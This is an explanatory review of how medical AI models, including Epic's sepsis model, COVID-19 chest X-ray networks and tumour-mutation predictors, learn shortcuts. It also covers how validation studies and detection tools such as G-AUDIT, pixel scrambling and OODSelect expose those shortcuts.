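The model could barely rank patients by their risk of sepsis before doctors began to suspect it. The researchers thought the model was relying on tests and treatments in the records that reflected the doctors' suspicion. Patients are usually less ill earlier in their stay, which could also explain some of the model's poor early performance. Even a model that ignored orders for tests and treatments would probably do worse at that stage. To isolate the effect of an order, researchers could score the same record with and without it.

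For a hospital that wants an early warning, 0.53 is the most relevant of these figures, whatever the cause. The 0.87 would matter more to someone identifying patients with sepsis for a report after they had left hospital, when using the doctors' orders would be sensible.

### Tests of the revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals train it on their own patients' records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the model's inputs still include the medicines patients receive. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. The company said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, that this definition did not exist when it built the first model.

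Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They excluded scores generated after a patient met the criteria for sepsis. In a second analysis, they also excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

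| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before sepsis or the first order | Threshold score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new model did better than the original at all four of the same sites, where the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 when the researchers removed scores from after the first order, which is good evidence that it depends less on doctors' orders than the original appeared to.

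The results varied considerably between sites. At Michigan, the model needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. The new version did worse at the two specialist centres, which treat more complicated cases, than at the systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that an earlier study of the original model at nine hospitals also concluded that it might be most useful where patients were less severely ill.

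Longer stays also give a model more opportunities to raise a false alarm. The median visit produced 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score for a healthy patient had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99⁹³ ≈ 61% for 93 scores

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10% for 11 scores

Scores taken 15 minutes apart are far from independent, so the real difference would be smaller. But the example shows why results can depend on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge a model by each patient's highest score. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. Staff would have had to check or silence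 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in that period.

The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in that situation. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, and doctors who relied on the model would have had no reliable warning for them.

The test's definition of sepsis also still depended on doctors' orders. The researchers counted an infection only if a patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so they would have missed any cases that doctors never treated. The model was already sending alerts, which could have prompted some of these orders. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch to the new version, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The researchers did not test whether the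 model reduced deaths.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Validation in surgical AI and other medical fields

Hospital software is still rarely tested independently. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis models without first testing them on their own patients. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with 92 international experts to list common mistakes in validating software that analyses videos of operations. Their review of published papers found that these mistakes were widespread.

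Video frames from the same operation look alike, so it is a mistake to treat each one as separate evidence. Suppose a model identifies instruments correctly in 90% of 100,000 frames from 20 operations. If the frames were independent, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points. But if accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across operations, the standard error is 10/√20, or about 2.2 points. A developer who used the smaller figure could claim that one model was better than another when the difference was due to which patients were in the test.

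An average over all frames can also hide failures in the most important part of an operation. If a model scores 0.95 on the 90% of frames that are routine and 0.50 on the 10% that show the most difficult stage, its average is still about 0.91. Accuracy ignores the order of the frames. A model whose predictions switch rapidly between two stages can score higher than one that makes a single longer error, although a surgeon would find the first almost unusable. Reinke and colleagues showed in experiments that ignoring how the frames are related could change which model ranked first.

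The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices since 2017, but by 2025 its panel for general and plastic surgery had approved only six. Reinke and colleagues attribute the low number partly to regulation, cost and the difficulty of fitting software into operating rooms, so it is not a direct measure of poor validation.

They give examples from other fields in which a good test result did not lead to a useful product:

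- IBM tested Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, on a narrow selection of cases from one institution.
- Google Health's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was accurate on stored images, but its developers had not tested how it would cope with the conditions in which clinics took their photographs.
- Software that points out polyps during bowel examinations had improved detection in earlier tests. In a randomised trial in community practice, it did not help doctors find more adenomas, the growths that matter clinically. It did produce more irrelevant findings and make the examinations longer.

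The polyp software's failure would be hard to find by scoring stored videos more carefully. A video test can show whether the software marks a polyp, but the trial also measured whether the doctor would have found it without help.

### One external validation or repeated local validation

An external validation can expose a mistake that the developer and its customers share. Epic's original model was already in use at hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan team tested it with a different definition of sepsis. Every hospital that uses a product can learn from one such study. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente called for external validation before hospitals widely adopt commercial models.

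A hospital may also have too few patients to test a model well. To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, it would need roughly

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 sepsis cases

At the 3.3% sepsis rate in the four-system study, that means about 11,000 hospital visits. A small hospital might need more than a year to collect them, and by then its patients or practices could have changed. The hospital could detect a severe failure sooner, but not a moderate decline.

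Michigan Medicine reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since more patients were seriously ill, but a hospital could not have learned how many from a 2019 study. Such changes are the argument for repeated local validation, and they are also why Van Calster and colleagues consider no prediction model ever finally validated.

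Local training strengthens this argument because each hospital that trains the new Epic model on its own records ends up with a slightly different model. The results from Emory are evidence that the method can work, but another hospital's version could have learned a shortcut from that hospital's records. All four health systems in the 2026 study had trained the model locally, so the study didn't measure how it performs without local training. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to test its own version.

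Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. A hospital could have compared the care-management algorithm's predictions with patients' costs every month and found no racial disparity, or tested the first sepsis model every month on scores from the whole stay and kept getting a high AUROC. An outside test with the same flaws would have produced the same results. Outside researchers are more likely to question the developer's definitions, as the Michigan team did, but they can test other definitions only if the hospital supplies the necessary records. These were the diagnoses and laboratory results for the care-management algorithm, and the times of the doctors' orders for the sepsis model.

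## Since 2020: COVID-19 X-ray models and the limits of testing on outside data

In 2020, researchers quickly built networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, partly because many places lacked laboratory tests. The networks scored very well on held-out images, but networks trained in the same way relied heavily on signs of where an image came from. Tests on images from other hospitals exposed much of this problem. Such tests can also mislead, because a shortcut may work at both hospitals, or because a model that scores better on average may do worse for a large group of patients.

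### Sick patients from one source, healthy ones from another

Many developers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. The positive images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which its curators had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negative images came from the NIH collection, which predates the pandemic and holds 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at one American hospital.

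The source of an image therefore determined its label. In the portable-scanner example, the mark matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases, but here any trace of the source matched it in every case. A network that recognised only the source could score perfectly on held-out images. DeGrave and colleagues call this near "worst-case" confounding.

A network with the same design as several published COVID-19 models did well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 would fall to 0.75 if it lost half of its advantage over chance.

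The researchers had expected the Spanish images to make a better training set, because the positive and negative ones came from the same region and the same research team had published them. But networks trained on them also did well on held-out Spanish images and badly on the first dataset. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

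DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether something other than a shortcut explained the drop. Performance fell just as much in simpler models, so the network's complexity did not cause the drop. The two datasets might also have used different definitions of COVID-19. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

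### Markers, shoulders and image borders

Heat maps showed that the networks sometimes used the lungs, but also the image borders, the outline of the heart and the left-or-right markers, whose style differed between the sources.

To check the heat maps, the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in log-odds) and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much.

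Patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the COVID-19-positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders in one negative image to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold.

They also trained networks to redraw negative images to look like positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs as a radiologist would expect, so the data did contain real signs of the disease. But they often changed the markers and borders too. The original classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the other class, which suggests that the redrawing had changed most of the features those classifiers used.

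### Shortcuts that pass an outside test

The half of the performance that remained on outside data was not all due to signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, and whether the beam had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If either feature is related to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the outside one, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass the outside test.

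Suppose that hospitals take front-to-back images of 80% of patients with COVID-19 and 30% of patients without it. A network that recognised only the direction would have an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75

at every hospital with these habits. An external validation would find no drop at all, although the network would know nothing about the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They found that half of the performance disappeared on outside data, but they did not measure how much of the other half depended on shortcuts, so "minority" is a reasonable inference.

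A 2021 systematic review by Roberts and colleagues found that none of the COVID-19 models it included was robust and reproducible enough for routine clinical use, according to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*. The datasets were too small or too mixed, or the developers had not validated the models sufficiently. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites another review, in which Wynants and colleagues judged most published COVID-19 prediction models to be poorly reported and at high risk of bias.

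Better data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals curated. The test covered only these two cues, so it can't show that those three datasets were free of shortcuts.

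### Identical training, different models

In the COVID-19 datasets, a network that ignored each image's source would probably have scored lower on held-out images than one that used it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, because the wrong rule scores best on the data. Its example is a skin-cancer network that Winkler and colleagues had found to rely strongly on surgical ink. A doctor who marks a mole may know things about the patient that the photograph does not show, so a network needs the ink to get the best possible held-out score.

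A network can also go wrong when a shortcut gives it no advantage on the data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. The pictures of stars and moons are a simple example. Because several rules do equally well, arbitrary details of training may determine which one a network learns.

One such detail is the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training, such as the network's initial weights. In their main experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the same network on the same data and changed only arbitrary choices like the seed. The copies scored nearly the same on held-out data. The researchers then stress-tested them, which included scoring subgroups separately, using data from a different source, and altering individual inputs to see whether the answer changed when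 it shouldn't.

The copies behaved differently on the stress tests in every field the researchers examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Some networks that differed only in their random seed learned different shortcuts.

The pattern of scores helps distinguish a structural failure from underspecification. Suppose five copies of a network all score 90% on held-out data. If they all score about 79% at a second hospital, the training data probably favor a rule that does not work there. If they score anywhere from 70% to 88%, the training data allow several rules, and some copies happened to learn better ones.

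An outside test of one copy is therefore weak evidence about another. A developer might test the copy that scores 88% on outside data, retrain the network a year later with a new seed, and release a copy that would score 70%, without seeing any sign of the drop in its held-out score. But underspecification also means that developers may be able to get a model that works better elsewhere without losing held-out accuracy, whereas in a structural failure they have to accept a lower held-out score.

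### Accuracy on the line

More optimistic research suggests that held-out scores are a good guide to which model will do best on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on held-out data and on data from a different source. Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but those with higher held-out scores still tended to do better there. Plotted against each other, the two scores fell close to a line.

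They found this pattern in several collections of everyday photographs, satellite images, wildlife pictures and an artificial task about the position of objects. It held across different network designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. According to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), several earlier papers that introduced new test collections had also reported it.

The line appears after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% accuracy becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so an improvement from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%.

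Some researchers took the pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. If many models differed as the mark-only and lung-based models did in the portable-scanner example, the line would slope downwards, because the models with the best held-out scores would do worst on new data.

Miller and colleagues also reported weaker correlations, for example in tissue images from different hospitals and for some kinds of artificially distorted photographs. Their results are compatible with underspecification, because a trend across models with accuracies from 50% to 95% is little help in choosing between five copies of a model that all score 90%. Average accuracy on the new data also may not reveal the failures that a stress test would.

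### Patients hidden by a good average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the new data where the line does slope downwards. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. The researchers record each model's held-out accuracy and whether it classifies each new example correctly. A program then searches for a subset of the new examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse.

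The program gives each new example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(held-out accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models, using the stretched accuracy scale. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the total weight close to S, the number of examples to select. The researchers repeated the search with larger values of S to find the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

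Such subsets existed in every collection they tested, ranging from 6% of the new data (250 of 3,929 sketches of animals and objects) to a reported 75% (55,000 of 71,433 chest X-rays). The table compares some of the selected subsets with random subsets of the same size and with the examples the models most often got wrong.

| New data | Examples selected | Correlation on all new examples | On selected examples | On random examples | On hardest examples |
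|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Wildlife photographs | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |

The wildlife models were trained on photographs from cameras at three locations, and the new photographs came from a fourth. The program tended to leave out photographs that resembled the training data, such as a daylight picture with a bobcat in the center. It selected more photographs in which the animal was partly hidden or the camera had used infrared.

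The X-ray task was to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. The proportion of normal images was almost the same in the selected subset (39%) as in all the new data (38%), so the program had not simply selected images from one class. But the selected patients differed significantly from the rest in sex, race, some conditions of the lining of the lungs, and the presence of medical devices.

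MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes the X-ray result by saying that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This is easy to misread, because a correlation gives the direction of a difference but not its size. Consider two invented models:

| | Accuracy on 75% of patients | Accuracy on the other 25% | Average |
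|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 90% | 81% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 75% |

Model A is better on average across all patients, but two percentage points worse for the group that makes up three-quarters of them. That difference is small enough that a hospital might still reasonably choose model A. The 78% and 80% figures are averages, so model A does not do worse on every patient in the larger group, and the size of a subset does not show how many patients a shortcut harms.

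### Could the selection produce the result?

OODSelect chooses examples by looking at which models fail on them, so it could find a pattern that is due only to chance. If 200 models guessed at random on 10,000 examples, the models with lower held-out scores would happen to guess right more often than the others on roughly half of the examples. Selecting those examples would produce a negative correlation between held-out score and accuracy on them, even though no model had learned anything.

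To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose the program's settings and the last 20% to measure the correlation. The negative correlations also appeared in the last group, where lucky guesses would not repeat because those models had played no part in the selection. Most of the correlations persisted, though they became weaker, when the models used for selection and testing had entirely different designs.

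The random subsets in the table show that taking fewer examples does not reverse the correlation. The correlations were also often positive when the researchers selected the new images that differed most from the training images. The program chose many of the same examples when it searched for subsets of different sizes, which would be unlikely if it were fitting noise.

These controls largely rule out chance, but they do not prove that shortcuts caused the reversals. The researchers held back some models but used the same new examples for selection and testing, so errors in the labels of those examples would affect both. If an X-ray of a sick patient is labelled "normal", a good model will classify it as abnormal and the test will count this as a mistake. Better models would make more of these apparent mistakes, and the held-back models would repeat them.

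The researchers argue that difficult or mislabelled examples can't explain their result, because the correlation on the hardest examples was near zero. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the correlation in the smallest of these subsets was exactly zero, as it would be if no model got any of the examples right. Some larger subsets of hard examples had negative correlations, down to −0.51 for the tissue images from hospital 5.

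Another result makes mislabelling a somewhat less likely explanation for the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general-purpose image-text models that they had not trained on these datasets. Among these, models that scored higher on the original data also scored higher on the selected examples, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels had caused the reversal, these models should have shown it too. The researchers warn that the result does not prove these models are robust, since both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

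*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models that score better on held-out data do worse on new data. Shortcuts can have the same effect, so this pattern alone does not show whether noise or shortcuts caused it.

The result for hospital 5 also depends on how the researchers measured the correlation. A few unusual models can distort the usual measure, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the models' ranks, and they report that their conclusions did not change. But for the 60,000 selected tissue images, the correlation was −0.62 by the usual measure and +0.28 by rank. The largest subset with a rank correlation below −0.3 contained 15,000 images, or about 10% of that hospital's images. The X-ray result is more robust, with a rank correlation of −0.32 for the 55,000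 images and −0.87 for a subset of 50,000.

The study is therefore good evidence that an average can hide a reversal, but not that this happens in most outside tests. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that the usual positive correlation "can be" a result of averaging, while in the preprint they write that it "often" is. The method is also expensive for a hospital to repeat, since it required between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. The researchers have published the subsets so that others can test models on them.

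### Cancer mutations and tumour grade

Finding out what the patients in a subset have in common can be difficult. In cancer research, doctors already record many of the relevant differences, so researchers can define the subgroups in advance.

Some neural networks are built to predict the mutations in a tumour from a microscope image of its tissue, which would be cheaper than a molecular test. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood and colleagues (2026) examined such networks using data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. Accuracy often fell when they tested the networks on patients who were alike in other ways.

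In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the tumour cannot repair certain errors in its DNA. A network can therefore predict BRAF mutations by recognising the effects of MSI, but such a network becomes less accurate when all the patients have MSI or none do. The difference between MSI and a BRAF mutation matters for treatment because tumours with high MSI often respond to immunotherapy, while doctors treat the most common BRAF mutation with drugs that target it.

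Networks can also use the tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for some predictions, the networks scored just over 80% while grade alone scored about 75%. Grade is real evidence about a tumour, but a doctor already has it before using the network, so the network added about five percentage points to those predictions.

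The relationship between grade and mutations can also vary between groups of patients. Dawood and colleagues trained models to predict mutations in the TP53 gene using endometrial tumours from one public collection, TCGA, and then tested them on another, CPTAC. They gave these AUROCs for two models in their published reply to the journal's referees:

| Model | TCGA, all patients | TCGA, high-grade only | CPTAC, all patients | CPTAC, high-grade only |
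|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Network that predicts several markers at once | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Both models used image features from TITAN, a network pre-trained on 330,000 tissue images and their reports. Another TP53 model did much worse. Its score fell from 0.70 on high-grade tumours in TCGA to 0.36 on those in CPTAC, which means it would usually rank a tumour with the mutation below one without it.

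The researchers attribute this fall to tumour grade, because high-grade tumours were more likely to have TP53 mutations in TCGA but less likely to have them in CPTAC. This can't be the whole explanation, since all the tumours compared were high-grade. The model may have used finer differences within that grade, or the fall may have another cause, such as how the laboratories prepared the tissue.

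One referee suggested that differences between the patients might explain why the scores fell within subgroups. Dawood and colleagues repeated part of the breast-cancer analysis on 717 white patients. The AUROC for predicting whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors was 0.85 for the whole group but 0.66 for patients with the lowest grade, so race does not explain the drop. But patients with the same grade are more alike, which makes them harder to rank, so a lower score within a grade does not by itself prove that a model relied on grade.

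The researchers warn that testing on outside data can make these models look better or worse than they are, depending on how grade and mutations are correlated in the new patients. They recommend reporting results within subgroups and comparing each model with a simple prediction based on grade. For now, they would use the models to decide which patients to test first and confirm the result with a molecular test.

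Other researchers are more hopeful. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a 2026 review of 110 studies, concludes that ordinary tissue images contain molecular information that networks can extract. This is compatible with the Warwick findings, since a network can use real molecular signs and still get much of its score from grade. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls generalisability "the central barrier" and adds that when a network and a laboratory test disagree, the network is not always wrong. Laboratories use several methods to detect MSI, and these sometimes give conflicting results.

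## Since 2020: methods for finding and removing shortcuts, and how well they work

The University of Warwick researchers already suspected that networks relied on tumour grade, and doctors had recorded it, so they could test for it. Developers often don't suspect a particular shortcut, or lack the records to check for it. Since 2020, researchers have built tools that search a dataset for possible shortcuts before training, tools that examine a trained model, and training methods that try to remove a shortcut. Most of the training methods work only if someone has already identified the confounder.

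### Scoring the data before training

A model can use an attribute such as the make of a scanner as a shortcut only if the attribute helps predict the label and leaves a trace in the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a tool called G-AUDIT that scores both properties. It measures an attribute's utility by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label:

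utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the portable-scanner example, half the patients are sick, so H(label) is 1 bit. Someone who knows whether an image has the mark can name the diagnosis with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mark's utility is therefore 0.53. In this example, utility could range from 0 for a mark unrelated to the diagnosis to 1 for a mark that always matched it.

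G-AUDIT measures detectability by training a separate network to predict the attribute from the image and testing it on held-out images. For diseases that change how an image looks, it trains one network on sick patients and another on healthy ones. Otherwise, the network could predict the mark's presence by detecting pneumonia, and the mark would seem detectable even if it were invisible.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

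| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's year and size have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic produced it. The researchers had resized all images to the same dimensions, so the networks must have detected the original size from other traces.

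In balanced data, a yes-or-no mark would have a utility of 0.05 if it matched the diagnosis in about 63% of cases. To estimate how much damage shortcuts could do, the researchers added an artificial mark that any network could see, varied how often it matched the diagnosis, and tested the networks on images where it always contradicted the diagnosis. Even with a mark only about as useful as the year or the image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a correlation would rarely reverse completely at a new clinic.

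Someone who knows the field has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut, since real evidence of disease is also useful and detectable. In records from 34,386 intensive-care patients, for example, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. As with the missing kidney tests in the pneumonia data, a missing value may reflect a doctor's judgement about the patient. A low score does not rule out unequal accuracy between groups. Skin colour did not help predict the label in ISIC 2019, but a model trained on those images could still be less accurate for patients with dark skin.

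G-AUDIT can score only the attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have automatically found the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, but a radiologist labelled those drains only after noticing the problem. The tool is more useful for attributes that computers store routinely and nobody thinks to check, such as image height. In a comparison with hundreds of trained models, an earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts.

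### Estimating performance at a new hospital without its data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, measured some shortcuts without first identifying them. They randomly rearranged the pixels within each X-ray, which destroys the shapes of the lungs and heart but keeps the number of dark and bright pixels. A radiologist can't read such an image, so if a network trained on rearranged images still predicts the diagnosis, it must be using something like the overall brightness, which often depends on the scanner.

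The researchers did the same with CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and the words and letters of discharge notes. They then estimated each model's AUROC at a new site by subtracting whatever the scrambled version had achieved above chance:

estimated AUROC = held-out AUROC − (scrambled AUROC − 0.5)

The study used 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. Some of its results, with small differences due to rounding, were:

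| Data | Held-out AUROC | Scrambled AUROC | Estimate for a new site | Actual AUROC at a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

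Ong Ly and colleagues report that the held-out scores were too high by 0.20 on average and that their estimates were within 0.04. The second figure slightly understates the error because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The average absolute error, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.05. Subtracting 0.2 from every held-out score would have given an error of about 0.1, so the scrambled images did add useful information.

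The estimate was far too low for the heart tracings. Scrambling changes only the order of the voltages, and one of the two conditions in this task, a thickened heart muscle, tends to raise the voltage, so the scrambled model may have learned some real evidence. When the researchers tested it on scrambled tracings from another hospital, it still had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with an average of 0.52 for all the scrambled models. The method also overcorrected for models trained on CheXpert X-rays. Their held-out AUROC of 0.79 was closer to the actual scores of 0.76 and 0.77 than the estimate of 0.72 was.

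The estimate can also be too high, because scrambling hides any shortcut that depends on position. For example, it can hide the higher shoulders in the COVID-19 X-rays, because moving the shoulders may not change the number of bright pixels. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest other ways to remove the medical evidence while keeping possible shortcuts, such as masking the lungs. Their method is an easy way to warn a developer who has data from only one hospital. But it does not identify the shortcut, and a good estimate does not replace external validation.

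### Looking for shortcuts in a finished model

Grouping similar heat maps exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag, but the method is much harder to use when the shortcut is complicated or few images lack it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried it on nine image datasets with known shortcuts. For four datasets, they could not sort the images well enough to use the result. For some of the others, they succeeded only after extensive adjustment, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have done the same. Their experience is evidence against relying on heat maps to reveal unsuspected shortcuts.

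One of the difficult shortcuts was a person's sex, which a network can recognise from hair, make-up, the jaw and many other details. A heat map that highlights the face doesn't show which of these the network used or why.

A counterfactual explanation, which is an edited image with just enough changed to alter the model's answer, can be clearer. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs where a watermark was usually bolder on the smiling faces. Some edits changed the mouth, but others left it the same and made the watermark bolder, which showed that the network was using the watermark. These edits are difficult to make because a tiny, meaningless pattern of noise can also change a network's answer.

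Tools that look for shortcuts in a network's internal representations can raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* ran 12 detection methods on synthetic data, and three reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but it would have missed the weakest shortcut in the test, which only five methods detected.

If developers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, they can edit that cue and see whether the model's answers change. Rubio and colleagues tested whether fake-speech detectors rely on silence by adding four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of each recording, leaving the voice unchanged. In one version of their detector, this raised the penalty score for errors by about 43 to 66 times the original value. But the detector processes only about four seconds of audio, so padding at the start could have pushed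 out much of the speech and exaggerated the effect.

In another version of the detector, the padding added at most 1.4 times the original detection cost, while one change to the sound's frequencies added 16 times the original. The larger increase is hard to interpret because such a change can also remove real signs of fake speech. An edit's effect is good evidence of a shortcut only if the edit changes the suspected cue and leaves the real signs intact.

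### Automatic searches in text and sound

In 2026, researchers used language models to propose the suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system for text classifiers that works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "contains the word *never*". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false.
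2. The system runs the code on the training data and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label. Each association has to appear again in a separate part of the data.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the system checks whether the classifier becomes less likely to give the associated label.
4. The system uses the confirmed patterns to sort the training data into groups for a repair.

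The second and third steps can give different answers. In MNLI, one of the datasets used, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The word *never* has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, so if a third of the pairs without it were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be. A classifier could therefore use *never* as a shortcut, but the odds ratio doesn't show whether it does.

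Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether two language models trained on MNLI relied on ten patterns. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on, a difference that an audit of the data alone could not have revealed. In a sentiment task, the system found no patterns that the classifier relied on, and attempts to correct for the unconfirmed patterns did not help.

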